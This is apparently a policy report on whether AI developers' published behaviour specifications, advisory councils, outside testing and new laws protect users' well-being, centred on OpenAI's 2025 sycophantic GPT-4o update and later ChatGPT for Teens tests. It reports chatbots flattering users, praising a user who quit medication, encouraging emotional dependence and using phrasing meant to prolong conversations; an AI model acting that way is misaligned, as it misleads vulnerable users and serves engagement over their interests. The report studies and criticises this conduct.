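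A small change in the weights of the training signals can reverse what a model learns about flattery while the published rule stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank answer to a bad business plan scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.95. If the thumbs-up signal has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the frank answer's total is 0.9 − 0.4*w* and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.35*w*. The frank answer scores higher when *w* is below 0.4. An engineer who raises *w* from 0.35 to 0.45 therefore makes training favor the flattering answer, perhaps without thinking about flattery.

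OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and it then ran A/B tests, which compare versions on real users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives the best account of what followed. Users preferred one of the handful of versions that reached A/B testing, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day. By then the product team had come to treat the rate at which people returned as an important measure.

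The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off because it validated users too readily and tried too hard to keep the conversation going. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy to confirm this, although Anthropic had built one in 2022. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published that February, OpenAI had already reported early results on how well its models followed the Spec.

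The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone at OpenAI had identified the danger. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. OpenAI's account implies that the company missed a breach of its own text, while the employees' account implies that some staff saw the breach coming and lost the argument.

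OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable numbers and decided to launch, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. When asked about a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. Other examples were alarming. In one cited in Georgetown Law's brief, ChatGPT congratulated a user who reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery and began restoring an older version on Monday.

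The Spec failed as a safeguard at the launch. It included guidance against flattery, but OpenAI launched HH because the update did well on measures of use, a decision the company later called "the wrong call". It is hard to credit the Spec with the withdrawal, because by Sunday the update was making OpenAI look ridiculous, and a company with no specification might well have withdrawn it just as quickly.

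Publishing the Spec did make it harder for OpenAI to present the model's new manner as a matter of taste, because its own rule condemned it. OpenAI acknowledged in its post-mortem that the Spec discouraged such behaviour. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Outsiders therefore had a standard to judge the model by and an admission that it had fallen short. This didn't help the people who used ChatGPT that weekend, because nobody with the power to stop the launch had to show that HH complied with the Spec.

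### Growth targets after the withdrawal

The withdrawal was less complete than it looked. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, and made it the default again for hundreds of millions of people. The company valued GG for its gains in mathematics, science and coding, but Altman described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG.

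OpenAI promised to treat problems with behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. That is the right fix for what went wrong in April. But Georgetown Law pointed out in July that OpenAI had not made it possible for outsiders to verify its fixes, or disclosed who had approved the update.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It was less validating and better at handling signs of delusion. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

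In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees who spoke to the Times, he told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. On October 27, OpenAI added a section on isolation and emotional reliance to the Spec and gave the section root-level authority, so no user, outside developer or system message can override it.

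Wanting more users is consistent with wanting them not to become dependent. OpenAI could have met its growth target by attracting new people or by making ChatGPT faster, and its spokesperson told the Times that people's return shows the product is useful. But the target had a number and a deadline, and the rule on reliance had neither, so an employee choosing between two versions in November would have known exactly how to measure growth but not reliance.

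After Google released a strong competing model, Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that his memo called for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. Such signals can reveal real faults, and OpenAI now had tests for sycophancy, but a feedback signal from users had helped cause the April failure.

Later release notes suggest that training has kept producing the behaviour the Spec discourages, and that OpenAI has kept correcting it. In March 2026 the company reduced one model's use of "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", which does little except prompt the user to send another message. On 29 October 2026, the day it published the new Spec, OpenAI also announced an update to make GPT-6 less flattering for users on the free and cheapest plans. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the main GPT-6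 model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change. These corrections count in OpenAI's favour, particularly if teasers raised usage. They also mean that, eighteen months after HH, OpenAI released a flagship model that was more flattering than the company wanted.

### Measuring models against the text

A published specification lets researchers test models without access to the company's training. *SpecEval* (2025) automated this testing with software that splits a developer's specification into separate statements about behaviour, writes prompts to test each one, and has AI models judge the answers. The study covered 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements. It mainly examined whether a developer's models satisfy that developer's specification when another of its own models is the judge. This is a lenient test because a company's models may share blind spots, but it still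 found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

OpenAI runs a similar test on its own models. Its grader, GPT-5 Thinking, uses the Spec, the conversation and a rubric for the relevant rule to score each answer from 1 to 7. OpenAI takes the median of five scores and counts 5 or below as a failure. Later GPT-5 models had pass rates in the mid-to-high 80 percent range. OpenAI sees real improvement over time, though it notes that older models score slightly lower because they are judged against newer rules.

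The test tries to cover as many of the Spec's statements as it can with a few examples of each, so its pass rate doesn't describe ordinary use. The pass rate also averages results across rules on subjects from copyright to self-harm, so a model could do well overall while flattering people excessively. GPT-4o's automated results looked good just before the April launch. The score on sycophancy and emotional reliance matters much more for this report's question than the total.

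Anthropic has published figures of that kind, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. It found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These were exceptions among the subjects on which people ask Claude for personal guidance. People may be especially vulnerable to flattery on both subjects, and the constitution's rule against flattery applies to them as it does to any other. Anthropic chose to measure this and publish an unfavourable result, which is more useful to an outsider than another page of principles. The figures don't show whether commercial pressure contributed to the result, since a model can learn to flatter simply because human raters enjoy it.

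When a model's behaviour doesn't match its published specification, the specification can be at fault as well as the model. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values a developer might endorse, such as honesty and kindness. They tested 12 models from four developers, and the models disagreed strongly on over 70,000 of the scenarios. On the scenarios that most divided OpenAI's own models, frequent violations of the company's Model Spec were 5 to 13 times as common as on other scenarios. Three AI judges assessed whether answers complied with the Spec, and their agreement was about 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If careful readers disagree that often about whether an answer follows a rule, a company accused of breaking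 the rule will usually have a defence.

### Advertising

Advertising tests how much the published values cover. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would show ads to adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and that it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as mental health.

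OpenAI did not have to weaken the Spec's rule on revenue to introduce ads, because the rule only forbids the model to pursue revenue. OpenAI explains that the Spec describes the model and not the entire product, and an ad below an answer is part of the product. The company could double the number of ads and still comply, provided the answers stayed the same.

Advertising can also distort training more gradually. Once each extra message can carry an ad, the people who choose reward signals and defaults have a reason to prefer answers that prolong the conversation. In its March 2026 description of the Spec, OpenAI interprets the rule on revenue as a commitment about its own intentions, to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is a better promise than a ban on upselling because it covers the training decisions that went wrong in 2025.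 Its weakness is that OpenAI decides which time counts as "non-beneficial".

Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026, promising that Claude would have no ads or sponsored links and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It argued that advertising would create incentives that could work against the helpfulness its constitution describes. It did not rule out revisiting the decision, but said it would be open about its reasons if it ever needed to.

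Both positions seem to have lasted the year. OpenAI was citing its advertising business as a source of growth at the end of November, and there is no sign that Anthropic has broken its promise. Anthropic did give up revenue and named its constitution as a reason, so the constitution deserves modest credit, though other causes also played a substantial part. Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses, so it gave up less than OpenAI would have. It also used the promise as marketing, with Super Bowl commercials that mocked ads in chatbots. Altman called the commercials dishonest and replied that OpenAI wanted to serve people who can't pay for a subscription. His point about access is fair, but it doesn't address the worry about incentives.

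### Cheap to write and cheap to change

A sceptic could argue that publication makes specifications worse, because a company that knows critics will quote its text has a reason to write commitments that nobody can prove it broke. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several principles already point to the answers in many of the new examples, so the examples teach little about hard cases. OpenAI also warned in the October 2025 Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and repeated the warning in the same words in its October 2026 announcement. The warning is honest, and OpenAI gives sound reasons for it, such as rules that are newer than the model and situations that training never covered. But it also gives the company a standing excuse, since a breach of the Spec never proves bad faith.

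A developer can also easily revise its published values. OpenAI has released at least eight versions of its Model Spec since May 2024. It says that when training teaches the model something inconsistent with the Spec, it may adjust "behavior or the Model Spec" to make the two consistent. Changing the Spec will often be sensible, because a rule can turn out to be wrong. But this policy would also let a company decide that its rule against flattery was too strict after finding that users like being flattered.

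The usual reply is that a dated text makes any retreat visible. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* wanted an OpenAI researcher's informal assurance put in writing because it would then be harder to go back on. The archive makes such checks possible. Within five days of the October 2026 Spec's release, Mowshowitz had compared it with the previous version and reported that OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level, where nobody can override it, to a level where users can. He also found that OpenAI had removed or reduced passages asking the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI had described those cuts as retiring style guidance, which would not have alerted many readers. Mowshowitz thought the two versions were similar overall, and OpenAI seems to have faced no consequences for the changes he disliked.

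The archive shows no weakening so far in the text on users' well-being. OpenAI made its text stricter by adding the section on emotional reliance in October 2025, principles for teenagers that December, and guidance on teenagers' relationships with the assistant in August 2026. During the same period, the company set its growth target, declared its code red and began to sell ads. Comparing dated versions of the text would reveal that a developer had deleted its rule against flattery, but it would not have revealed the problem with HH, which OpenAI released with the rule in place.

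## Checking who reviews claims about users' well-being

Comparing ChatGPT's answers with a specification can show that it flatters people, but not whether they become lonelier or more dependent on it. Checking a developer's claims about well-being therefore requires studying its users. The developer has the best data for this research and the most to lose from the results, so it matters who else takes part in the research and on what terms.

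Outsiders can help review a company's claims about users' well-being in four ways. They can sit on a council that the company appoints, run a study jointly with the company, test the product from ordinary accounts, or analyse data that a law or a court makes the company hand over. The table gives the usual terms for each.

| Kind of review | Who chooses the reviewers? | Who pays? | Who may publish? | Must anyone act on the result? |
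|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed council | The company | Usually the company | Usually the company | No |
| Joint study | The company and its partners | Either or both | The partners together, on terms outsiders rarely see | No |
| Outside testing | The testing body | Its donors, who may include AI companies | The testing body | No |
| Research on data the company must hand over | Researchers, with a regulator's or court's approval | Usually public or charitable funds | The researchers, within privacy rules | Only if a regulator or court orders it |

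### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI announced its council on 14 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members were to advise the company, ask it questions and help define healthy use of AI for people of all ages. They would have regular check-ins with staff and recurring meetings on sensitive topics. OpenAI added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The announcement gave the members no veto or right to publish their advice, and it did not oblige OpenAI to answer them. It also did not specify whether OpenAI pays them or how long they serve.

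The members were well qualified. They included David Bickham, who studies young people's use of social media at Boston Children's Hospital, and David Mohr, whose centre at Northwestern University works on technology for treating depression and anxiety. None specialised in preventing suicide, as one early article pointed out in its headline, *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. The council had eight members at launch, according to EMARKETER's *Well-being meets Wild West*. A later version of OpenAI's page lists six. It no longer includes Andrew Przybylski, a professor of human behaviour and technology, and gives no reason for the change.

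OpenAI used some of the advice in its product. Before formally creating the council, it consulted several future members about parental controls. They helped it decide which controls to build first and how to word the message a parent receives when a teenager may be in distress. Their advice was useful, but OpenAI had little commercial reason to resist it.

### Adult mode

The council's advice conflicted with OpenAI's plans for "adult mode", a setting that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. In August 2025, Sam Altman told an interviewer he was proud that OpenAI had resisted doing things that would "really juice growth or revenue" but conflict with its long-term goal. His example was a "sex bot avatar" (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, within hours of the council's launch, he surprised his own staff by announcing on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults.

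Altman cited the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". But he also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that AI erotica could make people emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told them it meant to go ahead despite their concerns.

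The members had good reason to worry about minors. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, and at times its system had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have let in about 12 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives a rate of about 10%, apparently for users of all ages. A company can let fewer minors through by treating every doubtful user as a child, but more adults must then prove their age or go without the feature, so choosing how strict to be is a commercial decision as well as a technical one.

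OpenAI had first scheduled the launch of adult mode for December 2025 and then for the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again, saying that other products came first but that adult mode was still coming. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. A spokesperson confirmed that it was "on hold", according to Business Today (2026). The company said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

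### Who stopped it?

Investors may have had the most influence. The Next Web reports that some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* describes their criticism, together with resistance inside the company, as decisive. Employees doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission. They had also warned of compulsive use and of users moving to more extreme material.

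OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when the engineers added such content to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. The company was also shifting its priorities towards a "super app" built around ChatGPT and productivity tools, and in the same week it closed Sora, its video generator. It faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had just told investors that these were among the main risks to its business.

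OpenAI would probably have shelved the feature even without the council, because its investors were reluctant, its staff were unhappy, its model produced illegal scenes and its age check failed for millions of children. The council's objection was not enough on its own, since OpenAI kept working towards a launch for about two months after hearing it.

The council can still take some credit, because OpenAI's stated reason for waiting, the unknown effects of emotional attachment, is close to what the members had told it in January. The council may have given staff and investors an argument, or only agreed with what they already thought. The Next Web includes the advisers among those whose pushback ended the project, while Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) mentions only employees and investors. At most, the record supports a verdict of *held together with other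 causes*, with the council playing a small part.

Adult mode was also a test with less money at stake than it first appeared. In October, Altman expected it to bring growth, but by March investors thought the upside was small and wanted OpenAI to concentrate on business software. The council has not yet been tested on a product that was clearly lucrative and popular with investors.

### A study run with the company

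A joint study can produce evidence that a council can only request. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two such studies in spring 2025, a randomised trial and an analysis of real ChatGPT use.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the trial. The researchers enrolled 2,539 American adults and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person to personal conversations, non-personal conversations or a free choice of subject. In total, 981 people completed the study, about 109 in each of the nine groups.

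Participants filled in four standard questionnaires. The table shows how their final scores differed, in points on each scale, after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores.

| Outcome (scale) | With one standard deviation more daily use | With the engaging voice instead of text, for equal time |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | −0.05 | +0.03 (could be chance) |
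| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1–5) | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | +0.04 | −0.04 |

People who used ChatGPT more ended up slightly worse off on all four measures. But the researchers did not assign how long people talked, so the extra use may have caused the loneliness or resulted from it. The differences are also small. A tenth of a point on a five-point scale would hardly be noticeable in one person, though it might matter across hundreds of millions.

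The results for the engaging voice come from random assignment and look reassuring, but they compare people who talked for the same amount of time. People given the engaging voice chose to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If longer use makes people more dependent, the comparison leaves out one of the main ways an engaging voice could do harm. A product manager, who would welcome the longer use, could read the table as proof that the voice is good for users.

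The trial has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using ChatGPT made people more or less lonely than not using it. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they could have missed an early increase. More than 60% of those who enrolled either did not finish or broke the study's rules, and they may have differed from the rest.

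The second study drew on data that only OpenAI has. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them. They also collected 4,076 survey replies and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of them rarely or never showed a given sign of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. In the trial, too, the heaviest users became more dependent and socialised less. A company that checks only the average user could easily miss these users.

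OpenAI had a lot of control over this research. Four of the trial's eleven authors worked there, and an OpenAI employee led the analysis of ChatGPT conversations. The trial tested OpenAI's own model on specially configured accounts, and OpenAI's staff removed personal information from the conversations before MIT received them. The funding and the agreement on publication are unclear from the trial paper. However, the researchers registered their questions in advance, an ethics board approved the trial, and OpenAI released the classifiers' prompts for others to use. The two teams also published a result that a company selling chatbot subscriptions might not have wanted published.

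Nobody at OpenAI was required to act on that result. The trial paper is dated 25 March 2025, and on 25 April OpenAI finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that flattered users. It had chosen the update partly because users came back to it more often.

### Testing ChatGPT for Teens from outside

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and features for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI made the unusually specific promise that the chatbot would not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). It also promised to alert parents to more kinds of danger.

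The nonprofit Common Sense Media happened to test ChatGPT's protections for teenagers in the five weeks before the launch. It repeated the tests from 25 August to 28 September, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) gives the results and rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

The most careful part of the work concerned crises. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental health prompts and judged that 201 called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. Testers then sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

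| Share of the 201 answers that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Common Sense Media emphasises the decline, and the fall in hotline referrals is probably real. On prompts about depression, they fell from 63% to 3%. But the number of answers with any resource fell by only about six out of 201, which could easily be chance, and more answers sent the teenager to an adult. The level is more worrying than the change, because on prompts about suicide and self-harm ChatGPT gave a resource 88% of the time both before and after, below Common Sense Media's standard of 95%.

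The tests also show how hard it is to distinguish care for users from attempts to keep them engaged. Before the launch, 28% of the answers to these prompts ended with a question; afterwards 2% did. Many of these questions were safety checks, such as whether the teenager felt faint, so the drop was not clearly an improvement, even though chatbots often use closing questions to keep people talking. ChatGPT also kept other invitations to continue. It told one tester who was describing symptoms of psychosis, "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing."

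ChatGPT still talked like a friend. When a tester said that their friends were worried about how much they talked to it, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," the same words it had used before the launch. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the new version wasn't acting very differently from the old one and that parents would have no way to notice. Some protections worked, including refusals of sexual roleplay, and ChatGPT generally did not give out methods of self-harm.

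OpenAI disputed the findings and said the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). OpenAI's most specific objection concerned alerts to parents. Testers had discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts, for up to an hour each, and no parent received an alert. After reviewing a draft, OpenAI replied that a parent's account and a teenager's must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and then added this requirement to its help page.

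That objection weakens the test of the alerts. Some of the accounts had been linked for less than three hours, though Common Sense Media does not say how many. Others had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. In its longer tests, Common Sense Media received four alerts, two of them before the launch and hours or days late. A parent who linked accounts on the evening of a crisis could not have known about the three-hour wait, because OpenAI published it only after the tests. The objection does not affect the results on crisis resources.

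Common Sense Media's work has weaknesses that OpenAI could have raised. The two rounds of testing were weeks apart, so a change to the underlying model could explain some of the differences between them. The organisation did not calculate how often its raters agreed. Its testers posed as teenagers, so they could measure what ChatGPT wrote but not its effect on readers. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) also discloses that the institute behind the tests takes money from industry, including makers of products it evaluates. The institute says it keeps full editorial independence, and the rating it gave OpenAI supports that.

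### Reviews of other developers

Testing from ordinary accounts doesn't need a company's permission, so it covers far more developers than joint studies. In April 2025, Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory tested companion chatbots from Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) concludes that nobody under 18 should use them. The same two groups then tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental health support for teenagers. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rates this use "unacceptable" overall, although the chatbots had become better at handling explicit mentions of suicide.

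General ratings differ more between companies. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* site lists Meta AI as an unacceptable risk and Google's two versions of Gemini for young people as high risks. Common Sense Media rates Claude a moderate risk. The organisation has changed its tests over time, so these ratings are not a reliable ranking.

None of this testing could follow real users over months. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did see unpublished material when it reviewed Anthropic in October 2026, but the review covered catastrophic harm from misaligned models, not users' well-being.

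### What a well-being claim must state

OpenAI advertised "stronger built-in safety protections" for teenagers. Nobody could test that claim as worded, so Common Sense Media had to decide what "stronger" should mean. A company has to state five things before others can review such a claim.

- Which good it means. Loneliness and dependence can move in opposite directions. In the MIT trial, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on ChatGPT, for equal time spent.
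- How it measured that good. A questionnaire records what people think of themselves, while a classifier records what they type. A count of closing questions would have scored ChatGPT for Teens as less engaging without revealing the lost safety checks.
- For whom the claim holds. An average over all users says little about the heaviest tenth.
- Over what period. A chatbot that cheers people up for a week could still isolate them within a year.
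- Compared with what. The alternative might be the previous version, no chatbot at all or an evening with friends, and the answer could differ each time.

The comparison matters because lonely people may seek out chatbots. *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, while personality and the size of a person's social network helped to predict it. A company that only compared its users with everyone else could mistake existing differences between the two groups for effects of its product.

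A reviewer could check, and possibly disprove, a claim like this about the hypothetical warmer assistant: "Among adults who were already heavy users, the share above the dependence threshold after six months is at most half a percentage point higher with the update than without it."

Naming the right group also makes the evidence much stronger. In the company's survey, 1.8% of people with the update scored above the threshold, against 1.5% of those without it. If everyone above the threshold belongs to the tenth of users who use the assistant most, the shares within that tenth are 18% and 15%. In a survey of only these heavy users, again with 20,000 people per group, the difference would be about 8 standard errors from zero instead of 2.4, too large to dismiss as noise. The company would have to select heavy users by their habits before the update, because the update itself changes how much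 people use the assistant. A trial the size of MIT's, with about 330 people in each of its text and voice groups, could not detect the original difference, because 1.5% and 1.8% of 330 are about five and six people.

Only the company can draw that sample, so an outside reviewer needs either its cooperation or a legal right to the data. In its October assessment, Common Sense Media asked for data sets, early access to products and the results of OpenAI's internal safety tests, all of which OpenAI could refuse to provide. Lawsuits may force OpenAI to disclose some of this sooner. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court has combined a number of cases about ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding. The plaintiffs can demand internal documents relevant to their claims, but they will look for evidence about particular deaths, which may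 not reveal much about the millions of users who are only a little worse off.

### Early access and borrowed credibility

The best argument for an advisory council is that it can act before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI's council objected to adult mode before any customer had used it, whereas Common Sense Media began testing ChatGPT for Teens a week after the launch, when teenagers were already using it. A company can also show advisers unreleased plans and embarrassing error rates if it trusts them to keep quiet. The advisers can be blunt in return, as with the phrase "sexy suicide coach", which an expert probably would not have used in a publication.

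Critics answer that such a council mainly lends its members' reputations to the company. OpenAI decides what the public hears about the council's advice, so it can announce agreement and omit dissent. On 27 February 2026, the month after the members unanimously opposed adult mode, OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name someone to alert if they may need support. The announcement credited the council's experts but did not mention their objection to adult mode. A reader could reasonably have thought that the experts were happy with the company's plans, and the public learned of the objection only through the press.

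The critics are right about the council as it stands, but that doesn't mean its members should have a veto. No user chose these experts, and adults may reasonably object to eight psychologists and doctors deciding what they can read. The members' unanimous opposition was valuable because OpenAI had picked them, which made it much stronger evidence than their approval would have been.

OpenAI could keep most of the candour and lose most of the false credibility by publishing the council's formal objections. Meetings would stay private, but if a majority of the council opposed a product, the company would have to publish the objection and its own reply before launch. OpenAI could avoid this rule by not asking the council about awkward products, so it would also have to list the decisions it must bring to the members, such as any feature meant for romance and any update it chose because more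 users came back.

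## Checking what the law requires

OpenAI could proceed with adult mode over its council's objections because the council could only advise. A legislature can impose rules that a developer cannot repeal. It can also let injured users sue, which Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations do not. How much this protects users' well-being depends on what each law covers. Some AI laws protect particular goods, such as safety from self-harm or freedom from manipulation. Others require developers to document how they handle catastrophic risks.

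### Laws that protect particular goods

| Law | Main duty | Who is covered | Enforcement and maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Prevent self-harm content, refer users in crisis to help, remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Operators of companion chatbots | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | In force; annual reports start in July 2027 |
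| New York's companion law | Detect signs of self-harm, refer users to help, remind everyone every three hours that they are talking to an AI | Operators of AI companions | State attorney general; $15,000 a day | In force since November 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Do not manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm | Anyone who supplies or uses an AI system in the EU | Mainly national authorities; €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is more | In force since February 2025 |
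| EU Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce serious risks to users' mental well-being | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | European Commission; 6% of worldwide turnover | In force, but reaches a chatbot only if it is designated or part of a designated service |
| China's measures on human-like AI | Do not design a service to replace social contact or create dependence | Public services that imitate human personality and emotional exchange | Internet regulators; warnings, orders to correct, suspension | In force since July 2026 |

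The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet "a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. People use ChatGPT for work but also confide in it, so a court would probably count it as a companion chatbot. The hypothetical warmer assistant, which remembers what a user said last month, fits the definition even better.

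The rules on crisis help cover users of all ages, but the break reminders go only to users whom the operator "knows" to be minors. An operator that avoids finding out its users' ages therefore has fewer duties. From July 2027, operators must also report how often they referred users to crisis services. A rising figure could mean that a chatbot is better at noticing distress or that more users are distressed. The total number of users would help tell these apart, but the statute allows the report to include only the referral count and the operator's protocols.

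SB 243 does not mention emotional dependence or engagement metrics, so the company could release the warmer assistant as long as it added the notices and the crisis protocol. A July 2025 analysis for the California Legislature describes an earlier version of the bill that would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required regular audits by independent third parties. The enacted text has neither provision, though these were the two most likely to affect a decision to release the update.

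Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* explains that the law covers companions that hold sustained, personalised conversations simulating a human relationship. Users cannot sue under it, and any fines go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Unlike California, New York does not make operators publish their protocols or file annual reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. A fine of $15,000 a day comes to about $5.5 million a year, while the warmer assistant brings in at least $160 million. California's private suits could cost more. If 200,000 minors could each show that a missing reminder had injured them, the minimum damages would be $200 million.

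The European penalties are large enough to influence a developer's decisions. At OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion, a 7% fine would be $3.5 billion. But to use the AI Act against the warmer assistant, a regulator would have to show that the assistant's manner was manipulative or deceptive, that it seriously impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, and that it led them to a choice likely to cause significant harm. The act's preamble helps the regulator somewhat, because it includes harm that builds up over time and doesn't require intent to harm. A rise from 1.5% to 1.8% on a questionnaire would still be a weak basis for a case about adults. A case about children would be easier, since the act separately forbids exploiting vulnerabilities due to age.

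The Digital Services Act is concerned more with evidence than with motives. Each year, a designated company must assess how its service could seriously harm people's mental well-being, reduce the risks it finds, and pay for an independent audit. It must also give approved researchers access to data. The company behind the warmer assistant could hardly write an honest assessment without mentioning its dependence survey. OpenAI reported that about 120 million people a month in the EU used ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation, and the Commission began considering whether to designate it. The Act already covers chatbots built into designated platforms. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok, after the chatbot produced sexualised images of real people.

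China's measures come closest to addressing the problem of the warmer assistant. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft that would bar providers from making dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Providers would also have to assess how dependent users had become and remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use. A company could still argue that dependence was a side effect rather than a goal.

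California has also moved towards limiting use itself. *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 laws on children and technology in September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that they include limits on chatbot sessions. Such limits directly reduce the engagement that a company might earn money from, unlike reminders, which a child can dismiss to keep talking.

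### Laws that require safety paperwork

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They may not punish employees responsible for safety who warn about such risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

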